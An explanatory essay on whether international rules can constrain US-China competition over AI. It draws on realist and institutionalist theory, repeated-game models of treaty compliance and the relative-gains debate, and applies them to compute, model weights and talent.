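# Whether rule-based international institutions can constrain great-power competition over AI

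## What do realists and institutionalists disagree about, and why does AI test them?

Scholars of international relations, the study of how states deal with one another, have long argued about whether treaties, international organisations and promises to limit weapons constrain states. Realists think such rules mostly record what powerful states wanted anyway. Liberal institutionalists think that rules, once in place, can change what even powerful states do. The dispute took its modern shape in the last decades of the twentieth century. AI tests these views because the strongest systems come from the United States and their closest competitors from China, and each government treats the technology as a source of military and economic strength. The practical question is whether an international rule could stop either country from doing something with AI that it would otherwise do.

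### Four terms

The argument depends on four terms, and a street market can illustrate all of them.

Anarchy means that there is no authority above states to enforce agreements between them. The American realist John Mearsheimer calls it "an ordering principle" in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). The term describes how the system is arranged and does not imply disorder or any particular amount of fighting. In a market with no inspector, police or court, traders may still keep to their stalls and pay their debts, but if one cheats, the others have to deal with it themselves.

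An institution is a set of rules, formal or informal, about how states should cooperate and compete. The traders' understanding about who sets up where and when would be one. An institution doesn't need an office or a secretary, though a big market may have both.

A great power is a state strong enough to put up a serious fight against the strongest state in the world. A power shift is a large change in how military and economic capability is divided among states. A similar shift happens in a street market when a bus stop opens beside one trader's stall and her income triples within a year. The rules about where traders can set up haven't changed, but she has less reason to respect them and her neighbours have more reason to worry.

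### Two theories

Realists explain how states behave mainly by anarchy and the distribution of power. In Mearsheimer's version, states have no protector, own weapons that can hurt one another, and can never be certain of one another's intentions. A state that wants to survive therefore watches its rivals' strength and tries to improve its own position. States often cooperate, but only as far as the competition for security allows. The great powers write the rules of institutions to suit their own interests, so Mearsheimer concludes that institutions have "no independent effect on state behavior" and matter only on the margins.

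Like realists, liberal institutionalists assume that states are selfish. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, a reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin (1995) argue that states with a common interest often fail to act on it because neither side knows enough about the other or can trust its promises. Institutions can help by supplying information and making commitments more credible and bargaining easier. When several deals would suit everyone, institutions can also single out one for all to settle on. The theory does not depend on goodwill, despite the word "liberal", and Keohane and Martin expect no cooperation where governments see no benefit to themselves.

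Keohane and Martin also ask realists why rational governments would commit money and reputation to bodies such as NATO and the European Union if those bodies made no difference. Mearsheimer's explanation was that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer a more congenial theory. Keohane and Martin found a collective delusion on that scale hard to believe. Their challenge is fair, but heavy spending on an institution shows only that leaders expected it to have an effect, not that it had one.

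Realists and institutionalists both assume that states are self-interested and that there is no world government. They also agree that powerful states shape the rules and that each state chooses whether to obey them. They disagree about whether the rules have any effect of their own. Keohane and Martin say they do, in the sense that "controlling for the effects of power and interests, it matters whether they exist".

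### When does a rule constrain?

A rule constrains a state if it makes the state act differently than it would have without the rule. Obedience alone doesn't show this, because the state might have acted the same way anyway, and no one can observe what it would have done.

A landlocked country that signs a treaty banning submarines will comply perfectly, but the treaty has no effect on it because it would have built none anyway. If a naval power that planned 100 submarines signs a treaty capping its fleet at 60 and then builds 70, it has broken the treaty, but the treaty has still led it to build 30 fewer submarines than it had planned. Someone who counted violations would therefore wrongly conclude that the landlocked country was more constrained.

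It is hard to tell whether a naval treaty constrained a state, because nobody can observe the fleet it would have built without one. Governments have reason to exaggerate their plans before negotiating, so that they can give up things they never much wanted. The states most willing to sign are often those that object least to the rule, which makes treaties look more effective than they are. Keohane and Martin concede the general problem that institutions rarely change while other conditions stay the same.

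Institutionalists can point to the political scientist Ronald Mitchell's study of treaty rules against oil pollution at sea, which found that states' compliance depended on the kind of rule. New rules on the tanks that ships could use greatly reduced deliberate dumping. Because the study largely compares one rule with another, differences in national power cannot easily explain the result. If Mitchell is right, institutions do have some effect. But tanker design did not threaten any country's survival, and the harder question is whether a rule can still constrain a government that thinks its security is at stake.

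### What the contest is over

Powerful AI is AI capable enough to materially change a state's military or economic position. A state that wants it must compete for several things, starting with compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones, so one government can withhold them from another.

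Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They fit in a file, which makes them much harder to guard than a data centre. Many Chinese firms publish theirs, so anyone can run and alter the models on their own machines, and a published file is nearly impossible to recall. Without the file, a rival can still gain some of a stronger model's ability by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Beijing rejects the charge.

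Skilled people are the third object of the contest, and they mostly move from China to the United States. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a December 2026 essay on American fears of losing to China, Qian reports that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Deployment, the use of models in offices, factories and armed forces, may matter as much as having the best model. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that China's factories generate data as they adopt AI, that this data improves the models, and that chip controls do little to interrupt the process. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical industry than about the most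 advanced systems, so China and the United States may be pursuing somewhat different goals.

### Where the United States and China stood in late 2026

The United States had a very large lead in compute and a much smaller one in models.

On 6 November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published an estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the site has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, projected to reach 141,000 by early 2028. The analysts measured the cooling equipment in satellite pictures, calculated how much power it could serve, and inferred the number of chips partly from Huawei's sales. This method is indirect, but they checked the power figure against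 the site's substation and backup generators, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reported. The bottleneck is chips rather than electricity. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of power as Huawei's, so a Chinese site with the same power supply as an American one would reach only about 40% of its compute.

According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. The 10% understates what Chinese firms can use, because they also rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total access in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1 million came through foreign cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

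The gap between American and Chinese models is usually measured by how long ago an American model reached the level of today's best Chinese one. On Epoch AI's index, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Estimates from 2026 are similar. In the spring, American government evaluators put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. They also found that the gap was widening, though The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that it held steady on an independent index. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, according to NDTV. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months.

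Some measures make the race look closer. Stanford University's AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, as The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported in April. This does not contradict the other measures, because a small difference in performance can still take months to make up. About half a year, give or take a few months, is a reasonable summary of the gap.

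The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's compute for training, yet leads in AI by only about six and a half months. It gives distillation as one of the main reasons the lead is so small. Washington therefore has a lot of compute it could withhold from China, but not much time to use its lead.

### Share, restrict, race

A state can respond to this position in three ways, and can do all three at once. Two of these are sharing and racing. A state shares when it gives others access to AI capabilities, for example by publishing model weights or opening data centres to foreign researchers. It races when it develops its own capabilities as fast as possible.

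States can restrict AI through denial or self-limitation. Denial keeps capabilities from a rival, as when Washington blocks sales of advanced chips to China. Self-limitation means accepting a ceiling on one's own AI, such as a cap on the size of training runs. A state can practise denial without its rival's consent, but few states would limit themselves for long unless the rival did the same, so an international rule would be useful for self-limitation.

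In American debate, denial and self-limitation have become linked. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China permits, and he wants that lead to be as large as possible. On this view, denial comes first and makes self-limitation possible. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and found nobody had a clear answer. If there is no such point, denial can continue indefinitely and self-limitation never begins.

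### Why AI is a hard case

Realists and institutionalists both usually treat the state as a single actor, but private firms build AI. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that privately owned machines had outpaced those of governments and universities. A government that signed a limit on AI would have to impose it on companies at home, and in China those companies keep changing. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading firms in the United States and a shifting group of dozens in China. The firms also have their own views on state policy. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, from which it would gain commercially, America defends its compute advantage and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Washington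 fails to act and Chinese firms catch up.

The same AI model can serve civilian and military purposes. When American evaluators tested DeepSeek's model, they examined its mathematics, software development and cybersecurity skills, because one system has them all. A model that finds flaws in a company's software so engineers can repair them can also find flaws in an enemy's software. A ban on the military capability would therefore deprive a country of much of the civilian benefit.

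Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a narrow window in which to pull ahead. Even if they overstate this, the speed of AI progress is a problem for any rule. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has been doubling every nine months, a sixteenfold rise in three years. If two states agreed to build nothing more powerful than today's leading machine, and the trend would otherwise have continued, then after three years each would be limited to a machine one-sixteenth as powerful as the one it could have built. By the counterfactual test, such a rule would constrain more every year it lasted, and the temptation to break it would grow at the same rate.

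Keohane and Martin suggested looking for evidence where underlying conditions have changed quickly while institutions have stayed much the same. AI could be such a case. Changes in power usually come from outside the agreement being tested, as when an economy grows or an empire collapses, but with AI, the activity that a rule would limit may itself shift the balance of power. A state that complied could therefore fall behind one that cheated.

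## How can rules bind states when nobody can enforce them?

Under anarchy, states cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. Realists and Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) both start from this problem. Institutionalists answer that the parties to a deal enforce it themselves, through how they later treat a state that cheats, and that institutions make this easier. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) gave the fullest account of how, and set out to show that realist pessimism doesn't follow even from realists' own assumptions.

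Keohane's argument depends on distinguishing cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each government's self-interested policy happens to suit the others, so nobody has to change anything. A landlocked country that signs a ban on submarines, for example, is in harmony with its neighbours. Governments cooperate only when their policies would otherwise clash and they adjust them to fit one another. Keohane therefore sees cooperation as a response to conflict or the prospect of it.

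### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Keohane used the prisoner's dilemma to show why selfish parties can miss a deal that would benefit them both. A prosecutor questions two guilty partners separately. If both stay silent, each gets thirty days in jail. If both confess, each gets a year. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner gets five years. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days.

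Two states that have agreed to limit a weapon can be in the same position. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with state A's first in each pair.

| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label these payoffs T for the temptation to cheat (5), R for the reward of mutual restraint (3), P for the punishment when both cheat (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). If the states meet only once, each should cheat, and both end up with 1.

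If they expect to meet again, cheating has a price. Suppose that each state keeps the limit until the other breaks it, and after that never keeps it again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government puts on the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the government is impatient, and also if it doubts that there will be a next round. A state that keeps the limit gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total. A state that cheats gets T now and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Keeping the limit is at least as good when

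δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With these payoffs, the threshold is (5−3)/(5−1), or 0.5. A government with a weight of 0.9 gets 30 from keeping its word and 14 from cheating. A government with a weight of 0.3 gets about 4.3 from keeping its word and 5.4 from cheating, so it cheats.

Permanent retaliation is a crude threat. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose work Keohane drew on, found that a milder strategy called tit for tat did well in many settings. A player using it cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move. But this forgiveness makes cheating harder to deter. With the payoffs above, a state facing tit for tat could cheat once, accept the sucker's payoff for one round and then return to cooperation, and deterring this requires a weight of at least two-thirds.

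### Why slow detection matters

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that the victim notices the cheating at once and responds in the next round. If the cheat collects T for n rounds before anybody responds, the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). With the same payoffs, the weight on the future, δ, then has to be much higher.

| Rounds of cheating before the other side responds | Lowest weight on the future that sustains the deal |
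|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) has the same condition in a continuous-time model, where doubling the time it takes to detect and answer cheating harms cooperation exactly as much as doubling a government's impatience.

How quickly inspectors must detect cheating depends on the payoffs. If a round is a year and both governments have a weight of 0.9, the deal in the example holds when cheating would go undetected for six years, but not seven. If mutual cheating is less harmful, with P at 2 instead of 1, the limit falls to three years. Governments can therefore tolerate weaker inspection when the breakdown of a deal would hurt them more.

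This is one precise way an institution might matter without having any police. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models institutions as investments that speed up the game by helping members spot violations sooner, settle disputes faster and organise sanctions more efficiently. A state that joins such an institution moves up a few rows in the table above.

### What an institution adds

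If bargaining were easy, states would hardly need institutions. The economist Ronald Coase argued that private parties can often settle conflicts by bargaining, and Keohane illustrated the idea with a paint factory that drops soot on a laundry's washing. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the factory has the right to pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to stop, and both gain. But Coase's result requires a clear legal framework, perfect information and costless bargaining, and world politics has none of these. Keohane argued that states build institutions because they supply a little of each.

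He thought information mattered most. He compared agreements between governments to the used-car market, as described by the economist George Akerlof. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer less for every car, and owners of good cars stop selling. Governments likewise know more about their own intentions than their partners do. Partners who fear deception discount any promise, so some treaties that would have suited everyone never get signed. An institution can narrow this gap by setting standards against which members judge one another, monitoring them, and giving officials from different countries regular contact. Keohane also concluded that secretive governments are at a disadvantage, because a government whose debates are visible can more easily convince others that it means what it signs. The leaks American officials often complain about can therefore make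 Washington's promises more credible.

Institutions also make some agreements easier to reach and others harder. They provide a place to meet, staff to prepare negotiations and principles that states don't have to renegotiate each time, so each further agreement takes less effort than the last. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the set of trade rules that preceded the World Trade Organization, a government could still strike a discriminatory trade deal, but other members would treat it as illegitimate and could justify retaliation. According to Keohane (1988), in *International Institutions*, the theory predicts institutions only where bargaining is moderately difficult. If bargaining takes no effort, states don't need institutions, and if it is too difficult, they can't build them.

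GATT also shows how links between issues can lead states to follow rules. Keohane imagined a government whose nut and bolt makers want protection from imports. The government might benefit from a quota if it considered only that industry, which he called "myopic self-interest". But it also wants other countries to open their markets to its semiconductors, and breaking the rules on bolts would hurt that effort. A government that considers its other interests may follow a rule even when doing so is a disadvantage in the case at hand.

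However, when Keohane wrote, GATT members had used the agreement's provisions for retaliation only once, and to no effect. A country that retaliates also hurts itself, while all members share the benefit of upholding the rules, so each would rather leave retaliation to others.

That is why he put so much weight on reputation. A bad name hurts only the cheat, and nobody has to organise the punishment. Governments choose partners and set terms according to how far they expect the other side to keep its word. This works only if others can see the violation and there are more deals to come. Reputation is also the part of the theory with the least evidence. Keohane admitted in 1988 that nobody knew how strong the incentive was, because scholars hadn't done the empirical work. He noted that governments which had defaulted on their debts apparently did not pay higher interest rates afterwards. Reputation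 probably matters even less between rivals who already expect the worst of each other.

### Cheating problems and coordination problems

Some agreements give no party a reason to cheat. Suppose two countries want a common format for reporting AI accidents, but each prefers its own. Once they settle on one, neither gains by departing from it, since a report the other side cannot read is useless to both. This is a coordination problem, in which the parties want to agree but rank the possible agreements differently.

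An institution's job depends on the kind of problem. To deal with cheating, it has to define violations, help members detect them quickly and ensure that violators face consequences in some area. A coordination problem only requires it to single out one solution and let everybody know, as the convention of meeting under the clock at Grand Central Station does for commuters. Keohane thought information was less of a difficulty in coordination problems because the parties have every reason to be frank about their plans.

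That last point holds when the parties don't much mind which solution they get. When they do mind, they have reason to bluff about the least they would accept. Fearon argued that almost every serious negotiation involves a bargaining problem and then an enforcement problem. There are many ways to write an arms or trade treaty, so governments first have to bargain over the terms. Then, with a few exceptions such as air traffic control rules, they have to stop one another from breaking them. He therefore thought scholars were wrong to ask whether an issue was a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma.

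### Do treaties ask for anything difficult?

In the early 1990s a group of scholars, among them the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, reported that states mostly obey their treaties with little enforcement. They blamed violations on vague texts, weak state administration and economic change more than on deliberate cheating, and recommended help and persuasion over punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, thought that these scholars had drawn the wrong lesson from good data. In their example, a school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals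 are a waste of money. She doesn't consider that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose what their treaties require, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect one another to break.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how differently its members must behave from the way they would have behaved with no treaty. The same comparison shows whether a rule constrains states. They model two countries with tariffs of 100%. A treaty to cut the tariffs by 5% holds if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. As the cut deepens, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from compliance, so the punishment has to grow. If countries value each period at 0.95 of the one before, the deepest cut that can hold is 37.19%, and it requires the threat of permanent retaliation. By the same logic, a fixed cap on AI supercomputers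 would need ever stronger threats of retaliation as the computing power states would otherwise build increased.

The objection is a bigger problem for people who count violations than for Keohane, who also compared cooperation with what governments would have done without it.

He still needs cases in which a rule affected what a state did, and the book has one. From the 1970s American governments protected many manufacturers by persuading foreign governments to restrict their own exports "voluntarily". Import quotas would have been simpler, since Washington could have imposed them without long negotiations, and they would have left more of the profit from higher prices in American hands. Washington often chose the export deals instead because they got round GATT's restrictions without openly breaking them. So the rule did change what a very powerful state did, and since the deals often had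 loopholes, imports could keep growing quickly. But the rule did not stop the protection, which suggests that the constraint was real but modest.

In the model used by Downs and colleagues, a deep treaty holds if the punishment for cheating is heavy enough, but they wrote that there was "precious little evidence" that states could go deeper without better enforcement. Institutionalists can accept this and reply that institutions are one way to make cheating less worthwhile. That reply is sound in theory, but institutionalists then have to find agreements that were deep as well as durable, and a high rate of compliance is no longer enough.

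### The price of a long future

The repeated game suggests that governments that care more about the future are more likely to keep a deal, but Fearon showed that they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because the deal will last. In his model, two states must choose between two agreements, each of which favors one of them. Both lose something every year they go without an agreement, and each waits for the other to give in. Once they settle, they play the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

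If neither gives way immediately, the expected delay is

(x−y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x−y)]).

Here the agreement yields a benefit of 1 a year for the two states to divide, x−y is how much more of it a state gets under the terms it prefers, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the yearly rate at which they discount the future. If the winner takes the whole benefit, each state loses 5 a year without a deal and r is 10%, the expected delay is one year. If r falls to 2%, meaning both governments are much more patient, the expected delay rises to five years. As r approaches zero, the delay grows without limit. Patience raises the value of the better terms and makes it easier to hold out for them.

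Fearon argued that governments bargained hard in GATT negotiations because they expected the result to bind them, and GATT's history fits this fairly well. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the American side's authority from Congress expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon conceded that complexity and domestic politics also slow negotiations, so the delays alone don't prove his case.

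Real negotiators can split the difference, whereas Fearon allowed his states only two possible deals and acknowledged that this was probably his most restrictive assumption. In standard models where bargainers can propose any division and know each other's position, they settle at once. When each is unsure how much the other would accept, some models still produce long standoffs, because tough negotiators hold out to prove that they are tough. Bargaining theory therefore doesn't settle whether the option to compromise would prevent standoffs.

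Keohane's work from more than a decade earlier suggests another reply. He argued that governments join institutions partly behind a "veil of ignorance", a phrase he took from the philosopher John Rawls. The oil-consuming countries in the International Energy Agency, for example, promised to share oil in an emergency without knowing how much each would have to give. A government that cannot tell whether a rule will favour it has less reason to hold out for a different one. This uncertainty is weaker when one side knows that it is ahead. A short agreement with a date for renegotiation would also lower the stakes, but it would remove some of the incentive to comply that comes from expecting a long future together.

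In Fearon's model, the state that loses less from having no deal will hold out longer and tends to get the terms it wants. A treaty too unfavourable to that state won't last, because that state is more tempted to renege. Keohane likewise accepted that an institution's rules reflect the relative power of its members. Realists also worry about how a rival might use its larger share of the gains, which is a separate problem from bargaining over terms.

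### What the theory requires

Institutionalists predict that rules will work when all of the following conditions are met. A rule that changes nothing therefore counts against their theory only if they were all met.

1. Both governments would rather have mutual restraint than mutual defiance, and both know it. Without a shared interest that they recognise, Keohane expected no institution at all. Whether AI offers one is a matter of dispute.

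2. Neither government expects a last round. If both know when the game ends, they will cheat at the end, and anticipating that, they have reason to cheat earlier. Keohane doubted that real governments reason so far backwards, and Fearon noted that a little uncertainty about the end date is enough to rescue cooperation. The danger is greater if a government believes that one successful breach would put it beyond punishment, since it is then back in the game that the two play only once.

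3. Each can detect cheating quickly enough for the size of the temptation. Fearon predicted what governments do when they can't. They talk about how to make monitoring possible, or sign vague statements for political reasons, or don't negotiate.

4. Somebody will retaliate, and can afford to. This is easier among a few states than among many. Axelrod and Keohane contributed to the collection that Oye introduced, which explained cooperation by the number of players as well as by their payoffs and the length of their shared future. With only two great powers, the injured party cannot leave the job to others, though each has many companies of its own to control.

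5. The two have other business that a breach would damage. Rivals who have already cut most of their ties have little left to link.

6. Going without a deal costs both sides a lot compared with the difference between good and bad terms. Otherwise they may spend years arguing over an agreement that each would prefer to none.

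## Why do realists expect great powers to guard their lead?

The repeated game assumes that each government cares only about its own payoff, or absolute gain, so a state that gets 3 from a deal is equally satisfied whether its rival gets 3 or 30. Realists argue that a state with no protector also has to care about its relative gain, meaning how its payoff compares with its rival's, because a rival that comes out ahead may one day use the difference against it. Two great powers could therefore turn down a treaty that would make both of them richer, even if neither could cheat on it.

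### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

Mearsheimer derived this view in 1994 from five assumptions:

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every state has some capacity to attack others.
3. No state can be certain that others won't attack it, and a government with good intentions today may have bad ones tomorrow.
4. States want above all to survive.
5. States think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate because rivals hide their strength and their aims.

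None of these assumptions alone makes states aggressive, and survival is a defensive aim. Mearsheimer argued that the assumptions together lead to competition. States fear one another because the victim of an attack has no higher authority to turn to and may be destroyed. They therefore rely on themselves and treat alliances as temporary. They also conclude that being stronger than others makes them safer, so they look for chances to gain power at others' expense and try to stop others from doing the same. A state is safest as a hegemon, a single state strong enough to set and uphold the rules for others.

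States still cooperate in Mearsheimer's theory. Germany and the Soviet Union joined against Poland in 1939, and the superpowers signed arms control agreements during the Cold War. He thought such deals were possible when they roughly matched the existing distribution of power and neither side had much reason to fear cheating. Similarly, he thought that changes in institutions' rules mostly reflected changes in power. NATO helped prevent a third world war, but he called it an American tool for managing the Soviet threat and credited the peace to the balance of power behind it.

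The most doubtful step in this argument is from wanting to be safe to wanting as much power as possible. Keohane and Martin pointed out that nobody thinks Switzerland or Argentina is trying to become the world's strongest military power. Mearsheimer could reply that he meant only states with the means to try. But Keohane and Martin noted that the United States had the means between the world wars and did not try.

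In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) restated the theory and applied it to great-power competition since 1800. According to India's World's summary, he holds that states under anarchy "have no choice but to compete". Competition has continued even as the number of great powers changed from several before 1945 to two during the Cold War, one from 1992 to 2016 and three since. He ranks China a close second to the United States, expects it to stay second until at least 2076, and thinks at least one major crisis between them in the next fifty years is likely. He also thinks institutions that include the United States, China and Russia are becoming harder to run.

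Two cases in Mearsheimer's own account fit his theory poorly. While it was the only great power, the United States helped China grow rich, and China turned some of that wealth into military strength. Russia has also sided with China against the United States, though Mearsheimer thinks Moscow and Washington would otherwise have strong reasons to balance against China together. He blames American policy for both, citing NATO expansion in the second case. That may be right, but it means great powers can ignore the pressures he describes for decades. His theory is then better at explaining the consequences of such mistakes than at predicting whether governments will make them.

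### A formula for relative gains

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made relative gains the centre of the realist reply to Keohane. He argued that institutionalists had dealt with the fear of being cheated and overlooked the fear of falling behind. He proposed that a state values an agreement like this:

utility = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain)

Here k measures how sensitive the state is to a gap. If k is 0, the state cares only about absolute gains, as in the repeated game. Grieco thought k was always above 0, even between allies, and higher between enemies.

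Grieco's formula changes some of the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint and mutual cheating leave no gap between the two sides, so they are still worth 3 and 1 to each. The value of cheating an honest partner rises from 5 to 5 + 5k, and the value of being cheated falls from 0 to −5k. To sustain the deal, each side must now put a weight of at least (2 + 5k)/(4 + 5k) on the future.

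Now suppose the deal is slightly uneven, and restraint gives A 3 and B 4. The deal is then worth 3 − k to A, and A will keep it only if it puts a weight of at least (2 + 6k)/(4 + 5k) on the future.

| k | Weight needed if restraint pays 3 and 3 | Weight A needs if restraint pays A 3 and B 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.86 | no weight is enough |

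When states care about relative gains, cheating also has to be caught sooner. If states value next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's, the even deal can survive six years of undetected cheating when they ignore relative gains (k = 0), but only two when k is 1.

Once k exceeds 2, A refuses the uneven deal, even though it would triple A's absolute payoff, because A then values the deal at less than the 1 it gets without one. Inspectors can't solve this problem, since A would refuse even if B kept every promise.

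The formula is crude, and Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that it can produce more cooperation than Grieco intended. If a state with a k of 0.7 expects to gain 25 while its partner gains 60, the deal is worth 0.5 to it. A state that accepts any deal worth more than zero would therefore accept this one, even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what a state has without the deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally benefits far more. The refusal point of 2 in the example allows for this, because it is calculated by comparing the deal with A's payoff of 1 without one. If that payoff were lower, A would be more tolerant of unequal gains.

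### How large is k?

Grieco's argument matters little if k is usually small, so much of the later debate was about when it is large.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains are a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states but a much weaker one among many. When there are other states, one that falls behind a partner can find allies against it. A state may also compare itself with the average of its rivals. If A has four rivals and signs a deal that gives A 3, B 4 and the other three nothing, A gains 3 while the average rival gains 1. A state that cares about its position should therefore want the deal more than if B were its only rival. If A refuses, it can't stop the others from making deals with one another.

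Snidal conceded that relative gains might still matter when few states are involved or when a larger group includes some much stronger states. Keohane and Martin cited him without these qualifications, writing that relative gains were unlikely to matter much whenever more than two states were involved.

In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) disputed Snidal's assumptions. He argued that states compare percentage gains, and that new states now usually come from the break-up of old ones. Under those assumptions, relative gains can still block cooperation among many states in a wide range of conditions. Grieco had objected earlier that Snidal's model avoided the problem by assuming that partners shared gains equally, which left no gap to worry about. When Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated the point, Snidal offered a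 further proof that didn't depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that both camps were wrong to start from what states want, and instead derived the concern for relative gains from the constraints that states face. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Miller's guide to the debate for students, compares this approach to economics. Economists assume that a firm in a competitive market and a monopolist both want profit, and explain their different prices by their different markets. Likewise, in Powell's model, a state worries about its rival's gains when the rival could benefit from using them to attack. If war is too costly to be worth starting, the state behaves as institutionalists expect. So k depends partly on the technology of war.

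Mearsheimer disagreed with Powell, arguing that periods when defence clearly dominates are rare because experts do not agree on how to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since a state cannot conquer a rival that can destroy it in return. But the superpowers had thousands of them and still competed fiercely over relative position. Mearsheimer also said that institutionalists who relied on Powell had borrowed a realist explanation, which made their theory a branch of realism. Keohane and Martin claimed instead that their theory includes realism as the case where states have little to gain from cooperating.

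Neither realism nor institutionalism explains when states care a lot about relative gains (when k is large). Miller complains that realists explain conflict, which varies, by anarchy, which is constant. He thinks institutionalists often invoke institutions just as vaguely. Powell's account is more useful because it predicts where each theory should work.

Fear of attack may not be the only source of k. Mearsheimer cited Michael Mastanduno's study of American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television, which found that Washington worried about relative gains even though Japan was an ally. Stephen Krasner found that governments negotiating over international communications cared a great deal about how the gains were divided and hardly at all about cheating. Mearsheimer accepted that military fear could not easily explain such cases, and suggested that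 governments may also want their own firms to beat foreign ones, or that people compare themselves with others. Either motive would make k positive even if states did not fear attack.

### The institutionalist reply

Keohane and Martin agreed that governments care about how gains are divided, and argued that this gives institutions more to do. Suppose A has a k of 3 and suspects a proposed deal would give it 3 and B 4. A refuses, because the deal would be worth nothing to it. If the true split is 3 and 3, the deal is worth 3 to A, and an institution that published reliable figures could lead A to accept. Keohane and Martin's example was an alliance whose members disclose their military spending and capacities, so that each can see that benefits even out over time.

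Information helps when the fear is mistaken. If the figures confirm that B gains more, publishing them will make A more determined to refuse unless B compensates it, for instance by handing over half a unit so that each gets 3.5. The example also comes from an alliance, where Grieco expected k to be low. Rivals have more reason than allies to doubt each other's figures and may consider their own too sensitive to share.

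Keohane and Martin's criticism of how realists use evidence is harder to answer. Mearsheimer wrote that states "must be motivated primarily by relative gains concerns", then accepted that such concerns may be weaker when defensive technology prevails. Keohane and Martin said that a scientific theory should state such conditions in advance. In 1990 Mearsheimer predicted that NATO might dissolve without a Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably weaken. By 1995 both were taking in new members. Keohane and Martin thought he had then retreated to claiming that institutions have "minimal influence", which is harder to disprove.

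Mearsheimer similarly complained that institutionalists had found almost no cooperation that would have failed without an institution. He noted that Keohane's main case, the International Energy Agency, had failed in the oil crisis of 1979. Keohane and Martin answered that they had never claimed institutions always work.

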